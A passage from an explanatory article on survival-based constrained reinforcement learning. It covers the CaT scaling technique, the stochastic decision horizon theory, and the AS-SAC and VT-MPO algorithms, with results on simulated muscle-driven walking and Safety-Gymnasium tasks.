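δ = 0.25 × 0.01/0.09 ≈ 0.03

They solved this by splitting the constraint in two. A loose limit of 0.08 always applies, and a strict limit of 0.01 applies only during contact and has its own scale. The same drift then gives δ ≈ 0.5. The separate scale increases δ ninefold, and a higher cap (0.5 instead of 0.25) doubles it.

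Limits on the debris's own motion also apply only after contact. Before then, the debris tumbles faster than the limits allow, and the spacecraft cannot slow it. If the limits were always active, they would reduce the reward from the first step, and the agent would learn nothing from the reduction.

With these changes, a single policy completed the whole task in 99.5% of 1,000 simulated trials.

### The survival constraint behind the scaling

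CaT began as a practical technique, and it was unclear which constrained problem this kind of scaling solves. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) identify that problem for any continuation probability α(s, a) between 0 and 1. They multiply both the reward and the discount factor by α, as CaT does with 1 − δ.

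Their interpretation uses two imaginary random events:

1. At each step t, the agent "survives" with probability α. Let Bₜ be 1 if it has survived every step up to and including t, and 0 otherwise.
2. An evaluation time T is drawn at random, with P(T = t) = (1 − γ)γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, T is 99 on average.

The second event is another way to describe discounting, because the average reward at time T is the discounted return multiplied by 1 − γ. Milosevic and colleagues show that the scaling corresponds to this problem:

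maximize the average of B_T × r_T subject to P(B_T = 1) ≥ ρ

The agent earns the reward at time T only if it has survived until then, and its probability of surviving must be at least ρ. In the worked example, the reward is always 1, so the survival probability is the value divided by 100. This probability is 0.90 after one violation and about 0.083 if the violation is permanent.

The theory covers any fixed α, so it also describes CaT once the caps and scales stop changing. In their own experiments, Milosevic and colleagues used:

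α = exp(−λ × total violation at this step)

Unlike CaT, this method adds up simultaneous violations instead of counting only the worst one, and its α never reaches zero. When rewards are positive, the agent can therefore always gain something by returning to safety.

The survival constraint is weaker than a limit on risk because it averages over time. Suppose a policy is safe for 300 steps and then always enters a state with α = 0. With γ = 0.99, its survival probability is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.951, so it satisfies a requirement of 0.95 even though every run ends in a violation.

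### A constant reward as an incentive to survive

The usual way to enforce the survival constraint is a Lagrange multiplier, η, on the survival probability. That probability is itself a return, namely the one an agent would get with a reward of 1 at every step, multiplied by 1 − γ. The Lagrangian is therefore:

(1 − γ) × (scaled return with reward r + η) − ηρ

The last term is the same for every policy. For a fixed η, the agent faces the original problem with η added to every reward.

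As in tasks with termination, the constant can change which policy is best, because the agent collects it only while it survives. Suppose a safe route has a reward of 0.1 per step, and a slightly unsafe route has a reward of 0.25 per step but α = 0.99. With γ = 0.99:

| Reward added at every step | Safe route | Unsafe route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12.4 |
| 1 | 110 | 62.2 |

The constant adds 100 to the value of the safe route but only about 50 to that of the unsafe route, which reverses their ranking. Any constant above about 0.05 would reverse it.

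Some reward functions already contain such a constant. If the aim is to minimize an effort f between 0 and 1, the designer can set the reward to 1 − f. The return multiplied by 1 − γ is then the survival probability minus a weighted average of the effort. The agent therefore has a reason to survive even with η = 0. If the resulting policy meets the constraint, the designer doesn't need to adjust a multiplier.

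If η = 0 does not bring the survival probability up to ρ, the algorithm can raise η during training until it does. All the limits enter through α, so one multiplier is enough for any number of them.

### Two accounts of what follows a violation

Many algorithms penalize departures from a reference policy π₀ to keep updates small or encourage varied actions. The penalty at each step is κ log(π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)), where κ sets its strength. When the reward is scaled, it is unclear whether this penalty should be scaled too. Milosevic and colleagues give two consistent answers, depending on what happens when the imaginary survival process ends.

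In the absorbing-state account, both the reward and the decision process end. Later decisions no longer count, so the policy cost shrinks along with the reward. In the second account, virtual termination, reward stops but the agent still makes decisions, so the policy cost is reduced only by the ordinary discount. The simulated robot keeps moving in both cases.

| | Absorbing state | Virtual termination |
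|---|---|---|
| What ends | Reward and decisions | Reward only |
| Weight on the policy cost after ten steps with α = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| Algorithm | AS-SAC | VT-MPO |

AS-SAC builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), which rewards varied actions. VT-MPO builds on maximum a posteriori policy optimization (MPO), which limits how far each update moves the policy. Both learn from stored experience. They store the raw rewards and violations and recalculate α each time they use the data, so old data remain valid if λ changes.

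As a side effect of the absorbing-state account, a constant in the policy cost affects which policy is best. Standard SAC can drop this constant because its total is the same for every policy. In AS-SAC, the total depends on how long the agent survives, so the constant penalizes the agent for surviving. Milosevic and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between continuing for a reward of 0.4 and stopping for no reward. The best policy continues with a probability of 0.71 if the constant is included and 0.98 if it is left out.

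### When survival and total cost agree

Let G be the total violation a run has accumulated by the random time T. With the exponential form of α, two different averages of G describe a policy:

- expected discounted cost = average of G
- survival probability = average of exp(−λG)

A CMDP limits the expected cost, while stochastic decision horizons limit the survival probability. These limits are equivalent if the total cost G follows an exponential distribution, where the probability that G exceeds b is exp(−b/τ). The expected cost is τ and the survival probability is 1/(1 + λτ), so each determines the other. For example, with λ = 0.2, limiting the expected cost to 10 is equivalent to requiring a survival probability of at least 1/3.

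In general they can differ without limit. Milosevic and colleagues prove this with two states and two actions. In the first state, the agent chooses between an action with no cost and one with cost M. Both lead to a safe state with no further cost. As M increases, the agent can keep its survival probability constant by choosing the costly action slightly less often. The table uses λ = 0.2 and a survival probability of 0.9.

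| M | Probability of the costly action | Survival probability | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.6% | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 10.0% | 0.9 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 10.0% | 0.9 | 1,000 |

A violation of 100 already reduces survival to almost zero, so a worse one has no further effect, but the expected cost keeps growing in proportion to M. A survival constraint limits the probability of a large total, but not how large the total can be. With these numbers, the probability that G is 10 or more can be at most 11.6%, the value in the first row.

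A survival constraint also can't enforce a budget for each run, because α depends only on the current state and action. To enforce one, a designer would have to add the remaining budget to the state, as in Sauté RL.

### Simulated walking with up to 90 muscles

Milosevic and colleagues chose human walking as their main application because exceeding a limit in walking indicates a poor gait rather than spending from a budget. They used three simulated bodies with 18, 22 and 90 muscles. The reward was 1 minus muscle effort, and a violation meant exceeding a limit on speed, joint torque, the share of active muscles or the force of each footfall, which was limited to 1.3 times body weight. With λ = 0.2, a footfall of 1.8 times body weight gives α = exp(−0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.90, so 1 − α is close to the δ of 0.1 in the worked example.

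They compared VT-MPO with Effort Weight Adaptation (EWA), an earlier method that keeps adjusting the weight on effort during training. They measured gait match, a score out of 100% for how closely the movement follows recorded human walking. The table gives the best average over three training runs and when it occurred.

| Body | VT-MPO | EWA |
|---|---|---|
| 18 muscles | 75.9% at 4 million steps | 75.8% at 20 million |
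| 22 muscles | 70.1% at 31 million | 69.3% at 41 million |
| 90 muscles | 62.9% at 21 million | 64.6% at 90 million |

The two methods reached similar scores, but VT-MPO reached its best score earlier each time and trained more steadily. Milosevic and colleagues caution that these times mark when each method peaked, not how much data it needs. Neither method optimized gait match directly, so the score could fall later in training. Human choices also influenced the score, because VT-MPO's designers searched for the limits that gave the best match, just as EWA's designers had searched for the best reward weights.

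AS-SAC reached nearly 90% with the simplest body in successful runs, but its results varied more from run to run.

In a separate test with the 22-muscle body, Milosevic and colleagues checked whether the constant in the reward was a strong enough incentive to survive. They trained a second agent for survival alone, ignoring effort. Its survival probability was 0.683, compared with 0.691 for the original agent, and its average violation was larger. A stronger incentive would therefore probably not have helped in this setup. Both probabilities are well below 1, so some violations remained even when the agent was trained only to survive.

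### Safety-Gymnasium and the CarButton failure

Milosevic and colleagues also ran eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with the usual cost budget of 25. The table gives average return, then average cost, after 1 million training steps. MPO is the version without constraints.

| Task | AS-SAC | VT-MPO | CPO | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,779, 0.4 | 829, 1.3 | 1,522, 20.0 | 1,136, 254 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,608, 0.2 | 2,021, 1.6 | 1,163, 18.2 | 8,654, 979 |
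| Humanoid | 5,549, 0.0 | 2,683, 0.3 | 881, 7.2 | 2,395, 1.2 |
| Hopper | 681, 3.5 | 1,293, 0.2 | 1,115, 18.8 | 1,643, 410 |
| RacecarCircle | 26.6, 22.6 | 1.0, 7.3 | 1.6, 21.5 | 1.1, 10.8 |
| PointPush | −0.3, 80.7 | 1.8, 13.4 | 0.4, 18.3 | 6.3, 36.3 |
| PointGoal | 25.6, 57.6 | 15.6, 59.6 | 8.2, 32.8 | 28.0, 56.5 |
| CarButton | 0.1, 311 | 15.5, 303 | −0.8, 41.0 | 26.0, 250 |

VT-MPO and CPO each met the budget in six tasks, and AS-SAC met it in five. In four of those five, AS-SAC had the highest return of any method within the budget. The short training favors AS-SAC and VT-MPO because, unlike CPO, they reuse stored data.

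The new methods failed on CarButton, the car's version of the Button task. Their average costs were higher than unconstrained MPO's and more than seven times CPO's. None of the eight methods tested met the budget.

Changing λ did not solve the problem. With a fixed λ of 0.005, AS-SAC had a return of 11.3 and a cost of 232. With λ = 0.1, both were zero, so the car stayed safe without doing its task. After 3 million steps with the standard settings, AS-SAC's cost fell to 4.0, but its return was −1.6.

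Negative rewards may be part of the reason. Safety-Gymnasium includes them, so Milosevic and colleagues added 0.1 to every reward during training. If a step's reward is still negative after this addition, a violation at that step makes the negative reward count for less, which weakens the incentive to stay safe.

Milosevic and colleagues also tested whether survival and total cost should agree in each task by checking how an unconstrained SAC agent's violations accumulated. For the two to agree, the probability that the violation total exceeds b must fall exponentially as b increases, starting from 100% at b = 0. The fitted curves started at about 77% for Ant, 81% for HalfCheetah, 63% for Hopper and 21% for CarButton. Milosevic and colleagues call Hopper a match in one place and a mismatch in another.

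The test is consistent with the good results on Ant and HalfCheetah and the failure on CarButton, but it doesn't reliably predict success. RacecarCircle's curve started at 0.5%, yet AS-SAC had the best return within the budget there. CarButton is also hard for other methods. The best algorithm from SafePO, a library of constrained methods, met the budget after 10 million steps with a cost of 11.9, but its return was only 0.1.
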